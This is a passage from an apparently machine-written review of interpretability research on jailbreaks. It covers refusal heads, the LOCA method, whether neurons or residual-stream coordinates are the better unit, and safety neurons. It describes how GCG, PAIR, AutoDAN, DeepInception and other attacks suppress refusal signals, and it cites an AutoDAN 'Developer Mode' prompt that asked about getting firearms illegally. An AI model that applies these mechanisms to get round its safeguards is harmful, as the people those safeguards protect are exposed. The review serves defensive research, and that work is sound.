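| Plain harmful request | none | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | none | −0.08 | 1.00 |
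| GCG | adds an optimised string | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | language models refine the prompt | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| CodeChameleon | turns the request into code completion | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | rewrites it inside another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | mutates human-written templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception | uses nested fictional scenes | 0.10 | 1.00 |

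He et al. conclude that every method suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the affirmation head, but their figures for this model show exceptions. GCG and PAIR do not affect the refusal head, and AutoDAN and GPTFuzz barely affect the affirmation head. With AutoDAN, the model sometimes began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so the state of the two heads before the first word does not determine whether the model will comply.

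The refusal score counts only what a component contributes directly to the next word. A head in layer 5 that triggers the refusal head in layer 21 would score low, however important it was. This probably helps explain why He and colleagues found the key components mostly in later layers. They also did not switch the heads off, so their evidence is closer to showing that the heads are selective than that they are necessary. They report that the shift in the two heads correlates with a probe's safety score for the prompt, at 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. But they used the probe's direction to help choose the words in the refusal score, so some correlation was already likely.

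Interventions on whole blocks suggest a wider network. Siu and colleagues searched for sets of attention and MLP blocks that could reproduce the effect of intervening on the refusal direction, and needed 28% to 48% of the blocks before the layer in question. The remaining blocks had almost no effect by themselves in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, but they had some effect in Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small, which suggests that the latter two models carry refusal more redundantly.

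Siu and colleagues also found that attention blocks supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The MLP contributions were more spread out, and some worked against refusal. A search limited to MLP neurons could therefore miss a large part of the signal. Identifying a single MLP block still leaves many neurons to examine, 11,008 in the case of layer 22 of Llama-2-7B.

Cheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to a model and traced its effect through the later layers. About 10% of the connections between later components were enough to recover 85% of the effect, while random sets twice that size recovered less than 10%. The vector worked mainly by changing the information that attention heads copy. Holding the heads' attention patterns fixed reduced the effect by only about 9%. These experiments trace the effect of an artificially added vector, and a jailbreak may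 act through different connections.

### LOCA: explaining one jailbreak at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a five-step method that starts from a successful jailbreak and looks for a small change to the activations that makes the model refuse again.

1. Take a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak of the same request. Run both and record the residual stream at one layer.
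2. Match the tokens of the two prompts. Since the jailbreak is usually longer, LOCA repeats tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree. The closing markers of the chat format are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one.
3. For each jailbreak token and each sparse autoencoder feature, estimate how much closer the model would come to its original refusal if the feature had the value it has in the plain request.
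4. Make the change with the best estimate.
5. Recompute all the estimates with that change in place, and repeat until the model refuses.

The third step measures closeness by the first token of the reply. Let p_o be the model's probabilities for that token after the plain request, and p_j its probabilities after the jailbreak. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. For token i and a feature with direction v, the estimated change is

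d(i, v) = [∇KL(p_o ‖ p_j) · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v],

where h_j is the jailbreak's activation at that token, h_o is the matching activation from the plain request, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to h_j. The first bracket is the rate at which the divergence changes along v, and the second is the distance to move. If the divergence falls by 0.5 per unit and the plain request lies 1.5 units further along, the estimate is −0.75.

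This is a first-order estimate, which treats the model as linear near its current state. Testing every candidate properly would take far too long. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, the prompt has over 600 tokens and the sparse autoencoder has more than 125,000 features, giving roughly 80 million candidates at each step. On Llama, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the real changes and were least accurate in the earliest layer.

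The fourth step is a narrow form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching one from another:

h_j ← h_j − v(v · h_j) + v(v · h_o).

This swaps only the part of the activation that lies along v, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on attacks from Kirch and colleagues' data set, using only pairs in which the model had refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. For the main comparison, they report 50 jailbreak requests in a caption, but 225 eligible pairs for Llama and a sample of 140 for Gemma 3 in the text.

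| Model | Average number of changes | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6–8 | early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 9 | layer 36 onwards |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 12 | by layer 10 |

The headline figure of six changes thus applies to Llama. Two earlier methods, by Lee, Breck and Arditi and by Yeo and colleagues (both 2025), often failed to produce a refusal even after 20 changes, though Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both to the task. Both methods average the gradient over all tokens and rank the features only once. LOCA uses token-by-token estimates and recomputes them, and it did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed these steps. The earlier methods' failures also serve as a control, since they show that 20 plausible changes do not automatically restore a refusal.

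The comparison favours LOCA, since the method minimises nearly the same first-token difference that the main measures use. In these results, a reply counts as a refusal if its first token matches the first token of the original refusal. This test can mislabel replies, because about 10% of the Llama pairs already began with the same word, for instance when a jailbreak asked for a numbered answer starting with "I." and the refusal started with "I cannot". Kumar and Ahuja therefore also had a classifier judge complete replies for 50 Llama prompts after all 20 changes, and LOCA still did better than the other two methods at every layer.

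In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly made changes at tokens in the user's instruction. By the middle layers, the changes had shifted towards the chat-format markers that follow the instruction, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal appears at those markers. Kumar and Ahuja also report a strong shift from words to punctuation, but this is partly because they count all the closing chat-format tokens as punctuation.

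Surprisingly, LOCA worked equally well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the instruction tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens of a plain harmful request carry similar safety information, so any of them can supply the missing value. If so, the effect of a change depends on where in the jailbreak it is made, and hardly at all on which token of the plain request supplies the value.

In one case study, an AutoDAN prompt told Llama that it was in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked how to get firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal, one strengthening a feature that normally responds to harmful requests and the other weakening a feature that responds to requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had hidden the harm and made the request look like programming. At layer 3 they needed five changes, which were much harder to interpret. One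 of the changed features responded to generic text, and the last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect.

Each of the six changes alters one feature at one token, but this can change all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream at that token, because a feature's direction can have weights on every coordinate. This doesn't settle whether such features are better units than neurons. LOCA shows that a few features can be enough to stop a particular jailbreak, but with tens of millions of candidates, other small sets might work just as well.

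### Local and global explanations

Kumar and Ahuja call their explanations local because each concerns one jailbreak of one request. A global explanation would cover all jailbreaks, for example that they all lower the harmfulness signal.

Some evidence favours a global explanation. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a vector from one class of jailbreak and used it to make quite different classes less effective. They suggest the attacks may share a mechanism. In most of their models, successful jailbreaks also had a significantly weaker harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

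The transfer between classes has another possible explanation. Joad and colleagues found that many different directions raise refusal in general. If the vector from one class of jailbreak also does this, it will work against other classes however they operate.

Measurements of individual attacks suggest that they work through several mechanisms. *HARC* (2026), a study of harmfulness and refusal directions, compared three attacks while the model was reading the prompt. DAN, a role-play attack, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR pushed harmfulness below zero while refusal was active, and CodeAttack lowered both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly after the model had started its reply, too late to change its course. Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred poorly to new attack methods, which is consistent with there being several mechanisms,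 although the probes may simply have detected the methods themselves.

Both accounts could be partly right, at different depths. Several attacks might change different features in the early layers, and those changes might all weaken the same refusal direction in the middle layers. Researchers would then find one mechanism or several, depending on which layers they examined.

For the same reason, changing only a few features per prompt can still mean changing many different features overall. With six changes for each of 225 Llama prompts, LOCA would make 1,350 changes. The number of different features needed to explain all the jailbreaks could be anywhere from six, if every prompt needed the same ones, to 1,350, if no two prompts shared any. Kumar and Ahuja do not report where their results fall in this range.

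The core and tail that Joad and colleagues found for refusal suggest something in between. Suppose that each of 225 prompts depended on three features from a shared core of ten and three features unique to it. The total would be 10 + 3 × 225 = 685 features, 675 of which would matter for only one prompt each. A search that averages over many jailbreaks would easily find the ten core features and miss nearly all the others.

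## Which unit should count as a neuron

The same jailbreak signal can be concentrated in a few MLP neurons but spread across many coordinates of the residual stream, because one neuron can write to every coordinate. Gan and colleagues' JailNeurons are coordinates, while *Perturbation Probing* lists MLP neurons, so their counts are not comparable.

### Rotating the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream have no built-in meaning, because the model can work equally well in a rotated version of them. If we replace the residual stream x with Rx, where R is any rotation matrix, we can make two changes to the weights so that the model behaves exactly as before.

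1. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by R. W_down becomes R W_down, and the token vectors and the attention blocks' output matrices change in the same way.
2. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ, the reverse rotation. W_gate becomes W_gate Rᵀ, and so on up to the final matrix that scores the vocabulary.

Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, (W_gate Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_gate x. Every neuron, attention head and token score has the same value as before.

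A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the residual stream is x = (3, 4) and a neuron has weights (1, 2), so their dot product is 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), but the dot product is still 8 + 3 = 11. The stream's first coordinate has changed from 3 to −4 with no effect on the neuron.

The rescaling step before each block complicates the argument slightly. In models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3, this step divides x by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Rotation doesn't change the length of x, so it doesn't change the number x is divided by. The learned factors do depend on the axes, but one can merge them into the next matrix before rotating. Some older models also subtract the average of all the coordinates. This singles out the direction that weights every coordinate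 equally, but not any individual coordinate.

Training is a more serious exception. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note that coordinates should in theory be no more likely than random directions to encode information, but that this doesn't hold in trained models. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes, and tentatively attributed the discrepancy to Adam, a widely used algorithm for updating a model's weights.

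Adam scales each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's own gradients, so the update depends on the choice of axes. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 4) produces an update in the direction (1, 1), because Adam scales both components to the same size. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the update points along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameters (*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, 2025).

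Adam can therefore make some coordinates unusual, but this doesn't mean that each coordinate has its own function. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared independently trained transformers, the largest being Pythia-70m, with about 70 million parameters. Their residual streams differed by essentially a random rotation. One rotation, fitted to a single batch of activations, was enough to transfer steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features from one model to another without retraining. If each coordinate had its own function, we would expect the streams to match after reordering the coordinates, without a general rotation. These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may differ, but a list of jailbreak coordinates from one model probably won't carry over to another that started training from different random weights.

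If masking 50 coordinates of the residual stream makes a jailbroken model refuse, the 50-dimensional subspace they span mattered to the jailbreak. But to show that the coordinate axes themselves are special, an experiment would also have to mask 50-dimensional subspaces at other angles and compare the results.

### Why MLP neurons are different

The same trick fails inside the MLP block. Changing W_down could undo a rotation of the neurons' activations, but the rotation would first have to pass through SiLU, which acts on each entry separately.

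The problem is easiest to see with ReLU, a simpler function that sets negative numbers to zero. Applied to the inputs (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so rotating the neurons changes what the block computes.

Reordering the neurons in a gated MLP block doesn't change the block's output, and neither does doubling a neuron's row in W_up while halving its column in W_down. These changes relabel or rescale neurons without mixing them. Neuron numbers therefore don't match between independently trained models either, but a researcher can look for a counterpart to each neuron, whereas a coordinate may have no counterpart.

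Researchers say that neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues, and describes such an architecture as one that encourages features to line up with the axes. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron responds to, but the answer may still be unclear because features may not line up with the axes.

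### The case against neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023, Transformer Circuits Thread) described one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another, in the image model Inception v1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

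A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can arise in small networks during training.

Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts: a weapon, computer code and a jailbreak. Gated neurons can take negative values, so each concept can have its own arrow in a plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. A later layer reads a concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's arrow. When several concepts are present, the activations are the sum of their arrows.

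| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Weapon score | Code score | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Jailbreak | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Weapon and jailbreak | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one or two concepts are present, only those concepts get positive scores, but when all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the later layer detects none of them. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur together. A real layer with 12,288 neurons has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two concepts can be much smaller than in this example.

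In this example, neuron 2 is necessary for recognising jailbreaks but isn't selective for them, because code moves it just as far in the other direction. A researcher looking for a jailbreak neuron would probably still choose it, because its value on jailbreaks is more extreme than neuron 1's. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves both code and jailbreaks at (−0.5, 0), where no later layer can tell them apart. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the jailbreak score only from 1 to 0.75.

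A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. For instance, two neurons could store two concepts along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

Another objection is to how researchers usually describe a neuron, which is by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a description that fits them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that these descriptions change with the dataset. Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary text, so a description based on web pages could fit those pages well and still miss how the neuron responds to a jailbreak.

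Some researchers still think neurons are the wrong unit. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that even with a perfect set of features, two unrelated features can end up with a strong connection that doesn't help the model, because features in different layers are connected through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all separate.

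### Circuits for grammar and state capitals

Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers had given up on neurons too early. Earlier work on circuits, the sets of connected units behind a particular behaviour, often compared sparse autoencoder features with the entries of the MLP block's output. That output is W_down h, where h is the vector of neuron activations, and it has the same arbitrary coordinates as the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used h instead.

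Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The measure m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. For each of four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their estimated effect on m, then tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. They kept those units, fixed all other units of the same kind at their average values, and computed

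faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything fixed) / (m in the full model − m with everything fixed).

If the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the chosen circuit by 3.6 and the fully fixed model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, is calculated with the circuit fixed and the rest of the model left free. A score of 0 is ideal and means that nothing outside the circuit can reproduce its effect.

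On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The rotation argument gives a reason to expect this, since one active neuron can change thousands of output coordinates at once. Sparse autoencoder features at first kept a small lead over neurons, but it disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, a ranking method that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats a neuron as separate at each token position, and the model has roughly 459,000 neurons per position. In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits made of neurons were also much smaller than those made of output coordinates.

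These 200 neurons are close to both sufficient and necessary for the task, which is a stricter standard than a probe meets. But the attention heads ran normally while the MLP neurons were tested, so the circuit leaves out whatever the heads contribute. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

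They also studied factual recall, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large estimated effects, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

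That neuron controls one step of the task, which is impressive for one unit out of hundreds of thousands. The groups are weaker evidence, because the researchers picked their members by hand and chose the intervention strength separately for each group.

### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied neurons across ordinary text instead of a single task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this kind of model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by 2.9%.

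The researchers then traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were polysemantic. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only this description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

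However, comparing against random text is an easy test, because a description that mentions only jailbreaks could pass it even if the neuron responds to all role-play.

The method behind the 92.2% figure picks the strongest neurons separately for each token. A neuron it removes on one token may be essential on the next, so the figure also doesn't mean that the other 7.8% of neurons account for nearly all of the model's behavior. The method left untouched one expert in each layer, which processes every token. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is counted.

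The same post extends the measurement to 23 models, counting how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the dense families (those without experts), larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
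| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are much larger than the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, but they don't contradict that result. Predicting ordinary text draws on grammar, facts, style and much else, while the agreement test involves only the choice between two verb forms. A jailbreak signal could likewise involve few neurons, even in a model that uses hundreds of thousands per token.

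Average loss barely reflects rare behaviour, though. If one token in 10,000 belonged to a jailbreak, and removing the weak activations doubled the loss on those tokens, the overall loss would rise by only about 0.01%. A model could lose its ability to recognise jailbreaks without visibly changing the 2.9% figure.

The boldest defence of neurons is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay by Cammarata, another Goodfire researcher. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. He attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and problems in older architectures. When he retrained Inception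 v1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". Counting poles also makes neurons look cleaner. In the two-neuron example, neuron 2 has two clean poles, one for code and one for jailbreaks, even though the three concepts are in superposition.

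### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John", though the prompts seem unrelated. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

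To read a neuron's output, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes how it works. Unlike the logit lens, which ignores everything the later layers would do, the J-lens first estimates their effect with

J_l = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at layer l),

taken over many prompts and token positions. If w is a neuron's column in W_down and W_U is the final matrix, then W_U J_l w estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each word's score.

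With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. This is good evidence that neurons don't usually write arbitrary mixtures on a single occasion. But a neuron can add its column on one prompt and subtract it on another, so it may still serve different purposes at different times.

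According to the survey, another limitation of the J-lens is that it works mainly at the level of single tokens, while many concepts take several tokens to express. Its readings are also noisy in early layers, and in late layers they mostly reflect the words the model is about to produce. A neuron that promotes the word "Sorry" would be easy to find this way, but a neuron that marks a long fictional framing as a reason to comply might be harder to find because it might not correspond to any single word.

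Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread across more neurons than the neurons' outputs might suggest. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so the researchers could still interpret them. If jailbreak signals are similar, researchers might be able to identify the neurons involved, but no small group of them would be necessary.

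Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on safety tasks. They picked neurons without labelled examples, using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on automated descriptions, the passages that activated each neuron most and the J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

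A detector that needs no labels is less likely to learn the quirks of a training dataset, which was a major weakness of whole-layer probes. But these neurons track the harmfulness signal, so they may not help explain why a jailbreak worked. Trained classifiers also outperform them, which suggests that useful information lies outside the selected neurons, although better selection might narrow the gap.

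### From grammar and facts to jailbreaks

On the evidence from 2026, neurons are a better default unit than coordinates. The architecture fixes their axes, and the direct comparison by Arora and colleagues favours them by a factor of about 100. Their advantage over sparse autoencoder features is less clear, since the two performed about equally well on grammar.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile some of the conflicting views. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that the residual stream needs more compression, and that noise would build up if concepts interfered everywhere. The first reason fits the sizes of actual models such as Qwen3-8B, where 442,368 neurons share a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, or 108 neurons per coordinate. If she is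 right, a jailbreak signal could be concentrated in a few neurons but thoroughly mixed across the residual stream's coordinates. Researchers could test this by comparing single neurons with single coordinates as jailbreak detectors.

None of these studies by itself shows that a neuron for jailbreaks exists. The most precise results concern verb forms and state capitals, the broadest concern ordinary text, and those closest to safety concern harmful text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post about Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results rest on and lists jailbreaks among the cases to test. What a neuron usually does could be a poor predictor of what it does on a prompt designed to make the model behave unusually.

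Researchers could apply the method of Arora and colleagues to jailbreaks by pairing each one with a plain request and replacing "is" and "are" with the first words of a refusal and of a compliant answer. But "The parent" and "The parents" differ in one word, while a jailbreak and a plain request can differ in hundreds, so many of the highest-ranked neurons might respond to the jailbreak's length, fictional setting or formatting. A version of the method without pairs measures each neuron's effect relative to zero. This avoids having to match prompts, but it would also give high rankings to neurons that affect the first word of any reply, jailbreak or not.

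## Neurons behind refusal and the recognition of harm

Most neuron-level studies of safety search for neurons using ordinary harmful requests and introduce jailbreaks only afterwards, if at all. This avoids the problem of pairing jailbreaks with plain requests. Such a search should find harmfulness neurons and refusal neurons. It cannot identify neurons that respond specifically to a jailbreak, but the neurons it finds may be ones that a jailbreak has to overcome.

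### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons whose activations change most during safety training. The work appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. The researchers first trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, using about 110,000 chatbot conversations. They then trained each model to prefer the less harmful of two replies, using about 42,500 pairs and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model.

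Comparing neurons between two versions of a model makes sense only if each neuron keeps its meaning. Chen and colleagues therefore used a lightweight training method called (IA)³, which learns one scaling factor per neuron and leaves the weights unchanged. Each neuron keeps the same weight column, and training changes only the size of its contribution.

The search has three steps.

1. The instruction-trained model writes replies to 200 prompts, up to 256 tokens each.
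2. This model and the safety-trained model both process the same prompts and replies. The researchers record every neuron at every reply token, which gives about 40,000 activations per neuron.
3. They rank the neurons by a change score,

S_i = √[ (1/N) Σ_t (b_i(t) − a_i(t))² ],

where a_i(t) and b_i(t) are neuron i's activations at reply token t before and after safety training, and N is the number of reply tokens.

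Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out. If an activation changes by 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 at four tokens, the average change is zero, but the score is 0.22.

A high score doesn't prove that a neuron affects safety, so Chen and colleagues tested the top neurons by patching. Ordinary activation patching measures the effect on only the next token, but the safety of a reply depends on all of it. In their version, the researchers run the text so far through the safety-trained model and record the activations of the chosen neurons. They copy those activations into the model without safety training, which then produces the next token. They add the token to the text and repeat the process until the reply is complete. A separate network trained to judge safety then rates each reply, with lower ratings for safer replies.

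Patching 20,000 neurons restored over 90% of the safety performance, according to Chen and colleagues. These were 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma, which the published abstract rounds to about 5%. The paper doesn't say exactly how it calculates the 90%. A natural measure is the share of the improvement that patching recovers,

(cost before − cost when patched) / (cost before − cost after safety training).

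Applying it to the paper's average costs, with the instruction-trained model as the starting point, gives these results on four sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

By this measure, recovery exceeds 90% only for Llama 2 and Mistral, and only on some sets. Dividing Gemma's patched cost on BeaverTails (−12.6) by its fully trained cost (−13.6) also gives more than 90%, but this ignores that its cost was already −8.2 before safety training. On JailbreakLLMs, a set of real jailbreak prompts from online platforms, the neurons recovered between 74% and 80% of the improvement, so they matter for jailbreaks too, though at least a fifth of the effect came from elsewhere.

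As a control, Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, and found no effect on safety. Patching a large number of neurons is therefore not enough by itself. The control is fairly weak, however, because safety training barely changed most neurons, and copying a nearly unchanged activation does almost nothing. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1. Chen and colleagues also compared blocks of 20,000 neurons from different parts of the ranking and found that the effect fell quickly further down, which is better evidence that the ranking tracks influence on safety.

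The training method also limits what the result can show about where safety training acts. (IA)³ could only rescale MLP neurons, so copying all of them would have reproduced the safety-trained model exactly. The experiment could not have found that safety training works through attention. It found that a few per cent of the rescaled neurons account for most of the change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train all of a model's weights, and say they don't know how this would affect the neurons.

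### The overlap with helpfulness

Many of the same neurons also mattered for helpfulness. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with pairs of more and less helpful replies and got a ranking similar to the one for safety. The rankings for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness, whereas two random lists of 20,000 neurons from Llama 2 would share only about 1,100.

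Chen and colleagues then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one. In all three models, replies became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that safety training often reduces helpfulness, an effect known as the "alignment tax", because the two goals require different activations from the same neurons.

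These neurons are therefore not selective for safety. A neuron that helps determine how fully the model answers any question could appear on both lists without representing harm. The columns of the top neurons in Llama 2 are consistent with this explanation. They decode mainly to food words, conjunctions or closing brackets, and none has an obvious link to safety.

Chen and colleagues also used the neurons to predict, from the last prompt token, whether a reply would be harmful. A classifier trained on BeaverTails using 1,500 of these neurons averaged 79.4% accuracy on four other data sets. Classifiers using these neurons did better on average than those using random neurons, especially when both used fewer neurons. This is consistent with the top neurons each carrying more information than random ones, while the signal as a whole is spread across many neurons.

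### Safety neurons in attention

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, reached a different conclusion, partly because they define a neuron differently. They count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention blocks as well as MLP blocks. For each harmful request, they estimate how much a layer's output would change without that row or column. They select the neurons for which this change exceeds a threshold on every harmful request in their collection.

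The selected units make up less than 1% of all parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of them are in attention, although attention has only about a third of each layer's parameters. The units that matter most are in roughly the first third to half of the layers. Like several other studies of this kind, the paper reports that disabling the selected units greatly weakens refusal, while disabling the same number of random units has little effect.

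The 77% figure may depend on how the researchers measure importance. For MLP units, they use the size of the vector the unit adds to the residual stream. For attention units, they approximate importance by the change in the attention weights, which is a different quantity. If both measures have to pass the same threshold, as in the paper's definition, the split between attention and MLP units depends on the measures' scales.

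The rule also uses no harmless prompts, so it could select units that the model needs for any text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues checked for this by testing general knowledge and arithmetic without the selected units, and scores fell only slightly. However, when they later excluded from the selection every unit that was also important for Wikipedia text, they found that too few remained to protect a model fully during further training.

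They then trained only the selected units on 50 examples of refusals to harmful questions, in a single pass through the data. The table shows the average success rate of plain harmful requests and three jailbreak methods, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR.

| Model | Before | After tuning only the selected units |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 93.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 70.8% | 4.5% |

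Scores on three general benchmarks rose slightly in every model, so the models still worked. After ten passes through the data, however, a version of Llama 2 scored zero on both harmfulness and general capability.

The results make a good case for tuning a small part of a model, but they are weaker evidence that safety resides in this particular part. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compare their method mainly with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful output. Comparing it with tuning the same number of random units would be more informative. Training can build a new safeguard in units that had little to do with the old one, and the method worked almost as well on base models, which had hardly any refusal behaviour to strengthen.

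### Subtracting the neurons that harmless prompts use

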